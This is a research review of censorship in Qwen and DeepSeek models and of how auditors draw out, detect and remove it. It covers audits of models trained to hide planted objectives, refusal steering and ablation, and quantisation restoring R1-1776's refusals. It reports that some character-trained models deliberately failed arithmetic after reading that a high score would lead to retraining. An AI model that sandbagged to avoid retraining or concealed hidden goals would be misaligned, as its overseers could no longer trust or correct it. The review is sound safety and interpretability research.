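These results are strong evidence that Qwen's weights contain facts that are normally missing from its answers. None of the methods supplies those facts. The worked examples and the honesty data are unrelated to Chinese politics, and Qwen models generated the answers in both, so the facts can't have come from a Western model. When fine-tuning raises the smaller model's score from 26% to 73%, most of the additional facts must already have been in its weights.

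Failing to draw out the remaining 27% of the facts doesn't show whether the smaller model never learned them or learned them but still doesn't output them.

The scores may also overstate what the models know. A model gets credit for a fact if one of its ten replies states it correctly and none contradicts it, and some facts are easy to guess, such as that the authorities put pressure on a jailed dissident's family. In sample replies about Liu Xiaobo, Qwen3-32B correctly reported restrictions on the freedom of his wife, Liu Xia, but called her Zhang Lili, Zhao Weigui or Zhu Yu, depending on the reply. Weak recall explains the wrong names better than political censorship does, since the replies already describe her treatment. The same answer can therefore contain facts that the model normally suppresses and gaps that no method will fill.

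### Can a censored model recognise its own false answers?

Casademunt and colleagues also tested ways to detect false answers without changing them. They compared methods by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to false and truthful answers:

balanced accuracy = (share of false answers flagged + share of truthful answers passed) / 2

Guessing gives 50%.

| Judge | Qwen3-32B's answers | Qwen3-VL-8B's answers |
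| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The censored model, told that another model wrote the answer | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The censored model, asked about its own last answer | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Linear probe | 71.3% | 82.7% |

The censored models judged their own answers fairly well when told that another model had written them. When asked directly about its last answer, the smaller model did worse than guessing. It reported errors after 52% of its truthful answers but only 21% of its false ones. The model had the knowledge to judge the answers in both cases, so the difference must come from how the question was framed.

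On the smaller model, the probe matched the prompted judge but made different mistakes. It caught 69% of the false answers and wrongly flagged 3% of the truthful ones, while the judge caught 96% and wrongly flagged 29%. These false-alarm rates are uncertain because there were only 31 truthful answers, of which the probe flagged one and the judge flagged nine. On the larger model, the probe wrongly flagged 43% of truthful answers.

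What the probe detects is also unclear. It was trained on 306 pairs in which the assistant makes the same true statement, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. Because only the instruction differs, the probe may have learned to recognise a model that is following an instruction to deceive, rather than one that is saying something false. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, its AUC was 0.61 for the larger model and 0.53 for the smaller one, where 0.5 is guessing.

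Casademunt and colleagues see the probe's success on censored answers as further evidence that the models represent whether those answers are true. But the probe could be detecting the evasive, official style of many false answers, just as a political probe can detect a topic rather than censorship. Researchers could check this by testing the probe on true statements in official language and false statements in plain language.

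Sparse autoencoders added little. The researchers trained them on ordinary web text and chat, then examined which features were active at the start of a reply. One feature for handing out leaflets activated on a question about how Falun Gong practitioners campaign abroad, which could be a useful hint. Most of the others only reflected words already in the text.

### Audits of planted behaviours

Most comparisons of auditing methods use models in which researchers have planted a behaviour, so they know what an auditor should find. In the best-known exercise, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden goal. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, the systems that score replies during reinforcement learning. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes containing chocolate.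 They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. The trained model also exploited the other five.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this.

| Team's access | Result | Total researcher-hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights, training data and sparse autoencoders | Found the cause | 1.5 |
| Weights, training data and sparse autoencoders | Found the cause | 31 |
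| Weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | Found the cause | 10 |
| Chat access only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

All three successful teams found the invented documents in the training data, so their success is not clear evidence that internal methods find more. One researcher with sparse autoencoders solved the problem in 90 minutes, but the third team used only the model's text output. It wrote the start of the model's replies until the model mentioned reward models and a study about them, which gave the team the right words to search for. Marks and colleagues later found that the fastest researcher's prompt would also have worked as a search query. Given that prompt, a small, unrelated text-search model ranked one of the invented documents 20th in a collection where only one in 10,000 was invented.

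Someone examining a Qwen derivative usually has the weights but not the training data. No team in the exercise was in that position, so it can't show how much internal methods would have helped such a person.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) removed this complication by giving auditors only the model. They trained one model to give hints about a secret word, another to follow encoded instructions, and a third to tailor its advice to the user's gender, and they trained each to keep its secret. Supplying the start of a reply revealed the second and third models' secrets more than 90% of the time. Sparse autoencoders helped less, as did the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into predicted words.

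Their explanation for the weaker internal results is that a model can refuse to reveal a secret without first recalling it, which leaves nothing to find in the activations. Similarly, a censored model that has learned to refuse any question about Tiananmen may never retrieve the facts it is withholding.

In the largest comparison, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, including a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and opposition to AI regulation. They produced 56 models by varying how they planted each behaviour and how they trained the models not to confess it. Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model with ordinary chat and one additional tool, and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour.

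Haiku succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations with chat alone. Its best tool, plain text completion with a second model writing a wide range of openings, raised the rate to 58%. Text completion gave no benefit when Haiku had to write the openings itself, so the gain came from the variety of prompts.

Internal tools helped most with the models that were easiest to audit, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the strongest training against confession, the tools did slightly worse than chat alone. Steering towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed these false leads.

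Using chat alone, the investigator discovered one model's opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 attempts. Sparse autoencoders raised this to eight by revealing features about regulation and criticism of government, which helped the investigator decide what to ask. But text completion with varied openings revealed the opposition 15 times. In other cases, sparse autoencoders revealed the right features, but the investigator didn't understand what they meant.

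Some of the failures may come from the models rather than the tools. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and found that only seven clearly showed their planted behaviour. The screening compared the models with Qwen3-14B, but AuditBench's main results come from versions of Llama, which may show their behaviours more reliably.

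### Do planted behaviours resemble inherited ones?

Planted behaviours only partly resemble inherited ones, and the differences probably make internal methods look better than they are. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by briefly training a model on one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that such training leaves an obvious mark on the activations for the first few tokens of a text, in models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the mark. Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem in an early draft, where internal methods worked unrealistically well on their secret-word model. They had to add ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data to correct this.

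Inherited behaviour is less likely to leave such a simple mark, because a developer's post-training covers many subjects at once and political framing can also come from pretraining. Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning can also miss a slant that a derivative model keeps unchanged from its parent, because subtracting one model's activations from the other's largely cancels it out.

Prompting methods that work on planted behaviours don't always work on inherited ones either. Cywiński and colleagues had great success asking a model to write the user's next message, on the theory that secrecy training applies mainly to the assistant's side of the conversation. On Qwen3-32B, the same method reduced the share of facts recovered from 69% to 54%. The model often continued past the user's message and gave another censored answer. Plain text completion worked on both kinds of behaviour,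 so it is the safer first choice for a derivative model.

Internal tools also failed to help in the most direct test on natural behaviours. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-27B without planting any. They showed another model a conversation and asked it to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Three tools that describe activations, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier tests on planted behaviours. The test did not cover discovery, so the tools could still be useful for finding subjects to investigate.

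### Where looking inside adds something

Internal tools have the clearest potential advantage when nobody knows what to ask. Marks and colleagues looked for features that were active on the token marking the assistant's turn in more than 90 of 100 ordinary conversations. They found 83, two of which concerned flaws in reward models. The search didn't require the conversations to mention that subject. The result makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because they had trained the sparse autoencoder on text that included the invented documents, and they thought of this search only after seeing one of the features. Crosscoders can similarly suggest political subjects, but a topic crawler can do so without access to activations.

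Internal methods may also help when a model doesn't explain its behaviour. *Pando* (2026) tested models that gave faithful explanations, misleading ones or none. When the explanations were faithful, prompting did at least as well as every internal method. When they were misleading or missing, gradient-based attribution, which measures how sensitive the output is to each part of the input, had an advantage. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that auditors who could only question models with planted biases succeeded more often when a model mentioned its bias in its written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). DeepSeek's distilled models usually leave their reasoning empty when they refuse China-sensitive questions, so an auditor has little to read.

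When there are too many answers to examine individually, the compute each method needs matters. A probe needs only a few thousand multiplications on activations the model has already computed, while a written judgement from Qwen3-32B takes roughly 32 billion per token. But a probe can create a lot of work if it raises too many false alarms. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 answers are false. At the error rates measured on the smaller Qwen model, a probe would flag about 6,500 answers, just over half of them false. At the larger model's rates, it would flag about 45,000, of which only one in ten would be false. It is sensible to run the probe first and have a prompted judge read the answers it flags, provided the probe has passed a test on the model in question.

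Tools that only read activations rarely reveal what causes a behaviour. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, when a prompt change altered a behaviour, one tool's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but described one as causing the other in only 0.6% of cases. Changing the prompt is often a simpler test. Gemma misdescribed the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 replies, and renaming the function's two parameters cut this to one in 30.

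Such an experiment identifies the words that trigger a behaviour, but not the part of the network that produces it. Finding that part takes steering or patching, and the results can be hard to interpret. When Marks and colleagues ranked features by how strongly they affected the hidden behaviour, the right ones came near the top only if the researchers made large changes and ignored whether each feature encouraged or suppressed the behaviour.

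## Which edits remove the behaviour, and what else do they change?

Several kinds of edit can remove most of a model's measured political censorship. The largest reported reductions come from further training and from changes to the weights, but steering a model while it runs can reduce censorship almost as much. Nearly all the figures come from the people who made the edits, and most measure how often a model stopped censoring, not whether its new answers were true.

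Counting censored answers doesn't show every way an edit can go wrong. After the edit, a model that used to refuse questions about Tiananmen may invent events, get worse at engineering problems, or answer with a different political slant.

### Retraining on new answers

In early 2025 the American AI search company Perplexity released R1-1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to remove Chinese censorship. The original R1 tended to answer sensitive questions with approved Communist Party messages, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*.

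According to Perplexity, as quoted in Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*, experts listed about 300 subjects that China censors, and the company built a multilingual classifier to recognise them. It then collected 40,000 prompts that the classifier flagged with high confidence, or about 130 per subject, all from users who had given permission. Perplexity fine-tuned R1 on curated pairs of questions and answers, as *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes.

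Real prompts are useful because censorship also affects questions that aren't mainly political. Neowin mentions that R1's handling of a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan made it less helpful for finance.

Perplexity's model page, *R1 1776*, describes a test with more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges estimated how likely a model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised reply. This can catch deflection and some slanted answers. It doesn't measure accuracy, although Perplexity promises that the model is accurate and factual. Perplexity also chose both the training subjects and the test questions. If the questions covered the same 300 subjects as the training, the test can't show how R1-1776 handles censored subjects that the experts missed.

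Conmy's experiment makes the main result plausible. In it, 660 answers written by Gemma nearly eliminated the denials that a Llama model had otherwise learned from Qwen, and Perplexity collected about 60 times as many prompts. Perplexity also reports that R1-1776 kept R1's maths and reasoning abilities. The removal may be fragile, though, since Rager and colleagues found refusals again in a quantised version of R1-1776.

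### Training a character that opposes censorship

Character training teaches a model a general description of how it should behave. In *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, Khursheed and colleagues wrote such a description, which they call a constitution, and added it to their basic compliance training in two ways.

The first version used conversations about different parts of the constitution. During reinforcement learning, a judge that did not see the model's reasoning rewarded replies that followed the constitution. The second version also trained the model on synthetic documents (invented texts based on the constitution) before reinforcement learning.

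The Qwen models with constitution training censored less than those with compliance training alone. But the constitution training also included examples aimed directly at censorship, which the basic recipe lacked, and these could account for the whole improvement. Khursheed and colleagues acknowledge that they had to specify objective answers on China-sensitive subjects, because a general description of the character didn't produce them.

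A worrying side effect of the synthetic documents was that models trained on them sometimes deliberately got simple arithmetic problems wrong after reading that a high score would lead to retraining. They did this most when their instructions gave them a goal to protect, but occasionally they invented a goal, such as being deployed. The version trained without the documents did this much less often, so a developer who only wants to reduce political slant may be better off without them.

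Other problems remained in both versions. The models still tended to agree with users who described delusions, despite training meant to prevent this. Helpful-only models also showed less sympathy. When a user mentioned a bereavement and asked an unrelated question, many answered the question and ignored the loss. The researchers never used the political examples without the compliance training, so that training may have caused these problems.

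### Steering away from political refusals

In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) tried to reduce a model's political refusals while keeping its refusals of harmful requests. They changed the model's activations as it ran, without changing its weights.

First, they measured how strongly each prompt triggered a refusal. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B judged five answers to the prompt, giving each a score z of 1 for a refusal and −1 for a normal answer. The judge also counted deflections, omissions and government-approved narratives as refusals, so a "refusal" in this study may be a slanted answer. The prompt's overall score is:

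c = Σ wₖzₖ

The weights w add up to 1 and are larger for answers to which the model assigns a higher probability. If four of five equally probable answers are refusals, the score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The researchers report generating the answers with greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable token. If so, the five answers would be nearly identical, and the score would be a poor measure of how much the model's answers vary.

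The researchers then used the scores to find a direction. As the example of Republican and Democratic tweets showed, a difference of means can pick up a lot of unrelated variation. García-Ferrero and colleagues reduce this by giving less weight to axes along which ordinary answers vary widely:

v = (Σ_A + λI)⁻¹(μ_R − μ_A), scaled to length one

Here μ_R and μ_A are the average activations on refused and answered prompts, Σ_A is a matrix describing how much the activations vary among answered prompts, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose the two averages differ by 1 on each of two axes, whose variances are 0.25 and 25. Ignoring λ, the direction before scaling is (1/0.25, 1/25) = (4, 0.04), which lies almost entirely along the axis with the smaller variance.

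The full method, weighted ridge, also weights prompts by their refusal scores and measures activations from a neutral reference point, o. The researchers credit the reference point with part of the method's success. But in the published formulas, it cancels out when they subtract one average from the other:

(μ_R − o) − (μ_A − o) = μ_R − μ_A

The score weights, or the way they calculate the variation, are therefore more likely to explain the improvement.

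They steered the model by adding a negative multiple of the direction at several layers. They tested directions from two sets of prompts. One contained only questions about China, 579 sensitive and 562 ordinary. The other was larger and also included maths, coding and general conversation. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model with 80 billion weights.

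| Direction | Prompts used to find it | Political prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Engineering questions correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 92.4% | 99% | 76.9% |
| Difference of means | China only | 33.2% | 81% | 72.6% |
| Weighted ridge | China only | 47.4% | 90% | 73.4% |
| Difference of means | Varied | 58.8% | 92% | 74.7% |
| Weighted ridge | Varied | 23.8% | 99% | 67.7% |

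The best version cut political refusals from 314 of 340 prompts to 81. García-Ferrero and colleagues consider this full removal, because some prompts encourage insurrection or serious crimes and they thought a refusal rate of 30 to 40% was reasonable. That argument works only if most of the 81 remaining refusals were to such prompts, which the overall rate can't show.

The same version still refused 99 of 100 harmful requests. Its settings were chosen to produce a large drop in political refusals with little change in the model's answers to 128 ordinary conversations. The selection procedure didn't include harmful requests, so this result wasn't guaranteed. The other seven combinations of method and prompt set refused between 81% and 92% of harmful requests.

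When the researchers applied the best method to two Qwen models with 4 billion weights, political refusals fell from 89% to 33% in one and from 81% to 35% in the other. But refusals of harmful requests also fell, to 55% and 78% respectively. The researchers suggest that larger models represent different kinds of refusal more separately. Three models are too few to establish this, especially as the largest also has a different architecture. Anyone who uses the method on another model would need to check again whether it still refuses harmful requests.

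The best version also had the lowest engineering score of all the 80-billion-weight versions, more than nine points below the unedited model. Its philosophy score fell by about three points, while its scores for maths, health and following instructions barely changed.

García-Ferrero and colleagues did not measure whether the new answers were true. They published examples of balanced answers and pointed out that steering can only bring out what the model already learned.

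### What did Frank's ablations remove?

Frank checked the content of edited answers more closely. After Frank ablated the political direction in Qwen3-8B, the model wrote about Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen. It wrote about Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, in which Mao invited criticism of the Party and then punished the critics.

Frank reports that 72% of the replies contained a wrong event or date, but the detailed results add up to 59%, with 39% for wrong events and 20% for wrong dates. Allowing for rounding, the total reaches 72% only if it includes the 14% of replies that lost the topic and produced generic text. Another 19% were incoherent. One of the 96 replies was accurate.

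Frank concludes that Qwen3-8B stores facts about these events together with the signal that triggers censorship, but the strength of the edits suggests another explanation. Setting α to 1 removes the political signal exactly, while the edits used values from 2 to 20, which reverse it. The direction runs from questions about other subjects to questions about sensitive Chinese politics. Reversing it could make the model treat a question about Tiananmen as a question about something else, which may be why it wrote about Pearl Harbor. Repeating the test with α = 1 would help separate the two explanations.

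Frank reports that ablation removed censorship cleanly in the other models (GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini) and produced accurate answers. Human raters classified 32 replies for each condition. The counts below come from Frank's percentages.

| Type of reply | Unedited | Political direction ablated | Safety direction ablated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
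| Politically evasive | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Confabulated | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Accurate replies rose from 15 of 32 (46.9%) to 17 of 32 (53.1%). With this sample size, an increase would have to be about eight replies to be unlikely to occur by chance. Nearly half of the unedited replies were already accurate, so there was limited censorship to remove, and four of the six evasive replies could still remain after the edit.

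Ablating the safety direction worked about as well, giving 25 accurate or partly factual replies compared with 24 for the political direction. So these results are only weak evidence that removing the political direction had any special effect on accuracy. They do show that the edit didn't cause these models to substitute one event for another.

Frank's refusal counts have a similar weakness. Before the edit, DeepSeek's model refused two of 48 prompts, Phi three and GLM five. Ablating the political direction ended these refusals. But ablating unrelated directions, such as one for formality, changed the number of refusals by up to two in DeepSeek's model, four in Phi and two in GLM. For DeepSeek and Phi, the largest of these changes is at least as large as the drop from ablating the political direction.

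The prompts were also in English. Reviewers had found Party framing in 78% of the unedited DeepSeek model's Chinese replies, so a test in Chinese would have given the edit much more to remove.

To limit damage to other abilities, Frank collected activations from eight prompts for each of several skills, including maths, coding and writing, and subtracted the part of the political direction that overlapped with them. This cleaning reduced the overlap from about 7% to almost nothing. In DeepSeek's model, the cleaned and original directions gave identical refusal rates. Qwen3-8B still confabulated after the cleaning, as might be expected, since knowledge of Chinese history was not one of the protected skills.

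### Stronger edits can bring the slant back

The study of three directions in Qwen3.5-9B found that too strong an edit made the model deny events or produce propaganda. The model has one direction for refusing and another that separates deflection from slanted answers. If these directions overlap, a strong push away from refusal may also move the model past factual answers and towards the official narrative. A developer who increases the strength until refusals disappear could therefore make the answers less accurate.

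In Frank's tests of Qwen3-8B, an α of 20 also made the text less coherent. Some incoherent replies contain no refusal phrase, so a simple refusal count would score them as improvements.

A large steering coefficient doesn't make up for a poor direction. When García-Ferrero and colleagues tested one version at 4 layers with a coefficient of −2, the model still refused 67% of political prompts, and its maths score fell from 96.7% to 90.9%. The best version used a coefficient of only −0.15 at 16 layers.

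The researchers also reversed the steering to make the model refuse more political questions about countries other than China, such as whether Britain's National Health Service is collapsing. The unedited model refused 25% of these questions. Weak steering raised this to nearly 50% with little effect on ordinary prompts, and stronger steering raised it to 72% with a modest increase in other refusals. When the steering was strong enough to block every political question, the model also refused most ordinary prompts. The direction evidently affects more than answers about China, which is another reason to test unrelated questions after any edit.

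### Commercial edits to the weights

Steering works only if the software running the model applies it each time. Changing the weights is more convenient because users can download the edited model and run it normally. In July 2026, García-Ferrero's employer, Multiverse Computing, did this with GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B. It reports that the edited models' response rates became comparable to those of models such as Llama 3 on an internal benchmark (Multiverse Computing, 2026). The company also names state-approved narratives as part of the problem, but a response rate doesn't measure whether answers are still slanted.

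Interpretic's edit of Qwen3.8-27B cut the rate of censored answers from 86.7% to 3.5%, the lowest reported rate after editing. *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), the Chinese version of *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, points out that Interpretic published neither a paper nor code, so outsiders can't tell which weights it changed or how it chose them. Interpretic tested the political questions only in Chinese. Qwen usually censors most in Chinese, but the edit might not work as well in English.

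Hirundo trains a model further to stop a particular behaviour while trying to preserve everything else, a method it calls behavioural unlearning. For Qwen3-Coder, it reports that censored, biased or propagandistic answers fell from 46.6% to 4.0% on its own set of 500 questions.

As Luria describes, the edited model also no longer showed the three security gaps between apps for different clients. The gaps had stopped being statistically significant, which doesn't mean they had disappeared. If the repeat test again used 190 apps per client, and about 65% of them were vulnerable, the smallest gap it could reliably detect would be roughly:

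2√(2 × 0.65 × 0.35 / 190) ≈ 0.10

The original gap between American and Chinese defence contractors was 11 percentage points. It could have fallen to 6 and still passed this test. One significant gap remained, between the American contractor and a neutral client.

Hirundo argues that the edit proves the security problem is in the weights and comes from the model's political alignment. The first claim is almost certainly right, because Hirundo changed only the client's name in the instructions. The second claim needs a control, such as a copy of Qwen3-Coder given the same amount of further training on unrelated material. If that copy's gaps also shrank, the political content of the unlearning wouldn't be the explanation. On ten other coding tasks, the edited model produced both working apps and vulnerable apps about as often as the original did.

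Hirundo later applied a small add-on to 17 decision models built on Qwen. Leybovich reports that this reduced their extra restrictions on China-related requests by 46% to 82%. A model with an initial gap of 23.1 points would still have a gap of about 4 to 12 points. Four of the 17 models still had a larger gap than Google's. Hirundo also tested accuracy on 110,520 requests, and no model lost more than one point. The edited models continued to block harmful requests, and the rate at which they wrongly blocked safe ones rose by no more than two percentage points. These tests of side effects are unusually thorough, but Hirundo ran them all itself.

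No outside group has replicated Interpretic's and Hirundo's October results. The closest to an independent check is Ozerov's test of Qwen derivatives trained to reduce bias. Some of those models kept part of the slant. Vals AI published the test on 12 October, before either company announced its results.

Unlearning can also suppress a behaviour without erasing what produces it, and steering can then bring much of the behaviour back. A low score on ordinary questions therefore doesn't mean the behaviour is gone from the weights. This may not matter to someone who only wants better answers, unless later training or compression undoes the suppression.

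### Does knowing the location help?

One way to try to change a behaviour is to find where the model stores it and edit that place. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tests this approach on simple facts. It uses causal tracing, which corrupts a model's input and then restores activations at one layer at a time to see which layers bring back the right answer. It then edits different layers to replace the stored fact.

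The tracing results didn't predict which layer would be best to edit. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing suggested the fact wasn't stored. In one variant of the task, tracing helped somewhat to predict whether an edit would succeed, but the choice of layer was a far better predictor.

Later work suggests that an edit's effect depends on how researchers locate the behaviour. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared edits to components that directly affect a model's output with edits to components that look up a fact earlier in the computation. Edits to the lookup components worked better when the question's format changed, and they were harder to undo with further training. Location may therefore matter more for how long an edit lasts than for whether it works at first.

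The political studies don't establish whether the layers that best track refusal are the best ones to edit. In the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, activations tracked refusal best at layer 42 of 48, with a correlation of 0.835, and García-Ferrero and colleagues used such correlations to choose which layers to steer. But Frank's ablations worked best in roughly the first half of the network. A late layer can track refusal closely simply because earlier layers have already determined whether the model will refuse. Researchers could test this way of choosing layers by applying equally strong edits to layers with high, middling and low correlations and comparing the answers.

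Developers can reduce a behaviour without first finding where in the network it comes from. Perplexity made R1 less evasive this way, by training it on new answers. Finding the source could still help limit damage to the model's knowledge and skills, but Frank's results for Qwen3-8B show that finding a direction that affects censorship isn't enough to prevent that damage.

### Neutral answers or a different slant?

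Most censorship scores improve whenever a model moves away from Beijing's position. A model that agreed with every accusation against the Chinese government, including false ones, could have no answers counted as censored and still be unreliable.

Ozerov's measure counts an answer as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, but also if it favours government authority on a question of values, such as how much a government should limit speech to maintain order. A model can therefore become less "pro-China" by becoming more accurate, as when it starts to acknowledge that soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989. It can also do so by replacing one political view with another.

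Hirundo calls its method "Westernization", which describes a different goal from neutrality, though the name doesn't prove that its models have a Western slant. The name *R1-1776* refers to American independence, so it may also suggest a goal other than neutrality.

Character training can produce a new political slant. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes several character-trained models, one of which expressed pro-America views when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. An AI judge flagged 81 of this model's answers in a test for subtle misbehaviour, and labelled 74 of them politically sensitive. The researchers thought the judge had been somewhat too strict about the pro-America answers, so the count partly reflects the judge's standard of neutrality. The researchers weren't trying to remove Chinese censorship, so the result doesn't show that an edit for that purpose would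 have the same effect.

Methods that add no training text, such as steering, avoid one source of new slant. García-Ferrero and colleagues argue that steering only removes restrictions and doesn't push the model towards any ideology. But the answers then depend more on pretraining, which can also be slanted, as it was in the Llama models trained on state media. Retraining can replace that slant, but the people who write the new answers also choose how to frame them.

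A tester could check whether an edit has made the model more accurate or just more hostile to the Chinese government by mixing true accusations against that government with false ones, such as an invented massacre. An edit that improves accuracy should make the model accept more true accusations without accepting more false ones. The tester should also ask matching questions about the United States and other countries before and after the edit. If answers about China become more critical while answers about similar American events become more favourable, the edit has probably added a slant.

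### How the edits compare

The reported effects can't be used to rank the methods, because each study used different models, questions and judges. A fair comparison would apply every method to the same Qwen model, ask the same questions in Chinese and English, and have people who didn't make the edits fact-check the answers.

| Method and model | Access needed | Reported effect | Side effects | Who measured it |
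| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on curated answers, R1-1776 | Weights and large computing resources | Less evasion and sanitising | Maths and reasoning reportedly unchanged | The company that made it, with human and AI judges |
| Constitution training, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Weights | Less censorship than compliance training alone | Agreement with delusions; deliberate underperformance with synthetic documents | The researchers who trained the models |
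| Refusal Steering, Qwen3-Next-80B | Activations at every use | Refusals and slanted answers down from 92.4% to 23.8% | Engineering score down 9 points; fewer refusals of harmful requests in smaller models | The researchers who designed it, with an AI judge |
| Ablation, Qwen3-8B | Activations at every use | No refusals in 96 replies, but only one accurate reply | 72% of replies confabulated | The researcher who made the edit |
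| Ablation, GLM, DeepSeek and Phi | Activations at every use | Accurate replies up from 15 to 17 of 32 | No wrong events | The same researcher, with human raters |
| Targeted weight edit, Qwen3.8-27B | Weights | Censored answers down from 86.7% to 3.5% | Unknown | The company that made it, with an unnamed AI judge |
| Behavioural unlearning, Qwen3-Coder | Weights | Censored or slanted answers down from 46.6% to 4.0% | Similar results on ten other coding tasks | The company that made it |
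| Add-on for 17 decision models | Weights | China gap down by 46 to 82% | Accuracy down by one point at most | The company that made it |

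## What do further training and compression do to inherited behaviour?

Further training and compression can leave an inherited behaviour in place, weaken it by accident, or bring it back after someone has removed it. The clearest case of a return is in R1-1776, the models Perplexity retrained to undo DeepSeek's censorship. One of these models discussed sensitive topics at 16 bits per weight but refused many of them when compressed to 8.

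### How R1-1776 became censored again

Rager and colleagues ran their topic crawler on R1-1776-70B, which Perplexity had made by retraining DeepSeek-R1-70B, itself a retrained Llama model.

The 8-bit version of the model refused ten groups of China-sensitive topics, including Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system, while the 16-bit version refused none of them. This difference appeared in both English and Chinese. When Rager and colleagues asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit model left its reasoning empty and said it could not answer. The 16-bit model reasoned about the crackdown and then described the protests.

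DeepSeek-R1-70B also leaves its reasoning empty in most of its refusals, so compression seems to have restored a specific earlier behaviour, not just damaged the model in general. But the 8-bit model still discussed protests and subversive content, two of the twelve groups of China-sensitive topics that DeepSeek-R1-70B refused.

Perplexity tested the 16-bit version during development but used the 8-bit version, which was more censored, in its production API. A Perplexity engineer confirmed this, and the company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

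### How a change can disappear in rounding

In *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, guesses that the model had learned not to refuse in a way too brittle to survive rounding errors. A reply to the post offers the simpler explanation that if Perplexity's training moved the weights by much less than the gap between the values that 8 bits can store, rounding would move most of them back.

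A basic form of quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

Here N is the number of bits and max|w| is the largest weight in the block, ignoring its sign. The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements of R1-1776. If the largest weight is 0.64, the step at 8 bits is 0.64/128 = 0.005. Suppose training then adds 0.001 to two weights:

| Before training | After training | Before training, rounded | After training, rounded |
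| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.101 | 0.102 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.100 | 0.105 |

The first weight's change disappears. The second weight crosses the midpoint between two steps, so its change becomes five times as large. If weights are spread evenly between steps, about one in five will cross a midpoint. At 4 bits the step is 0.08, so only one in 80 will cross.

*QUAIL* (2026) argues that when enough weights round to their old values, the compressed edited model becomes almost identical to the compressed original. In the example, though, rounding preserves the average change from training, because one weight in five moves five times as far and the rest don't move. Replacing a small change in every weight with large changes in a few may destroy a brittle behaviour.

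There is good evidence that compression can reverse an edit. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested ways to remove knowledge of news articles or the Harry Potter novels from models. With methods also designed to preserve other abilities, the models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge. After 4-bit compression, this rose to 83%.

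However, 8-bit compression had almost no effect. With one method, a score for reproducing the novels' text was 13.0 before compression, 12.4 at 8 bits and 75.6 at 4 bits. R1-1776-70B returned to its inherited behaviour at 8 bits, so small weight changes during fine-tuning probably don't explain it, unless Perplexity's were unusually small. Refusals may also be more sensitive to compression than memorised text. In DeepSeek's small distilled models, a single token after the opening marker largely determines whether the model reasons, so a slight shift in that token's probability can change the whole reply.

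Another reply points out that DeepSeek trained R1 with 8-bit numbers, so compression might partly restore its original state. This explanation fits the 70B model less well because that model's weights came from Llama.

Researchers could test these explanations by counting how many weights round to the same 8-bit value in DeepSeek's and Perplexity's 70B models. They could also add random noise, about as large as the rounding errors, to the 16-bit version. If the noise alone brought the refusals back, that would support Marks's guess.

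Some edits survive compression. *KUDA* (2026) describes an unlearning method whose effects lasted after compression to 8 and 4 bits, although 4-bit compression somewhat reduced the models' other abilities. Zhang and colleagues made edits last by using a higher learning rate on only the most relevant parts of the network. For one method, this cut the text-reproduction score after 4-bit compression from 66.0 to 0. But the score for related knowledge the model was supposed to keep also fell, from 53.2 to 43.2.

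### Does fine-tuning only cover up earlier behaviour?

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) offered an early explanation for such returns in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They argued that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that the model keeps.

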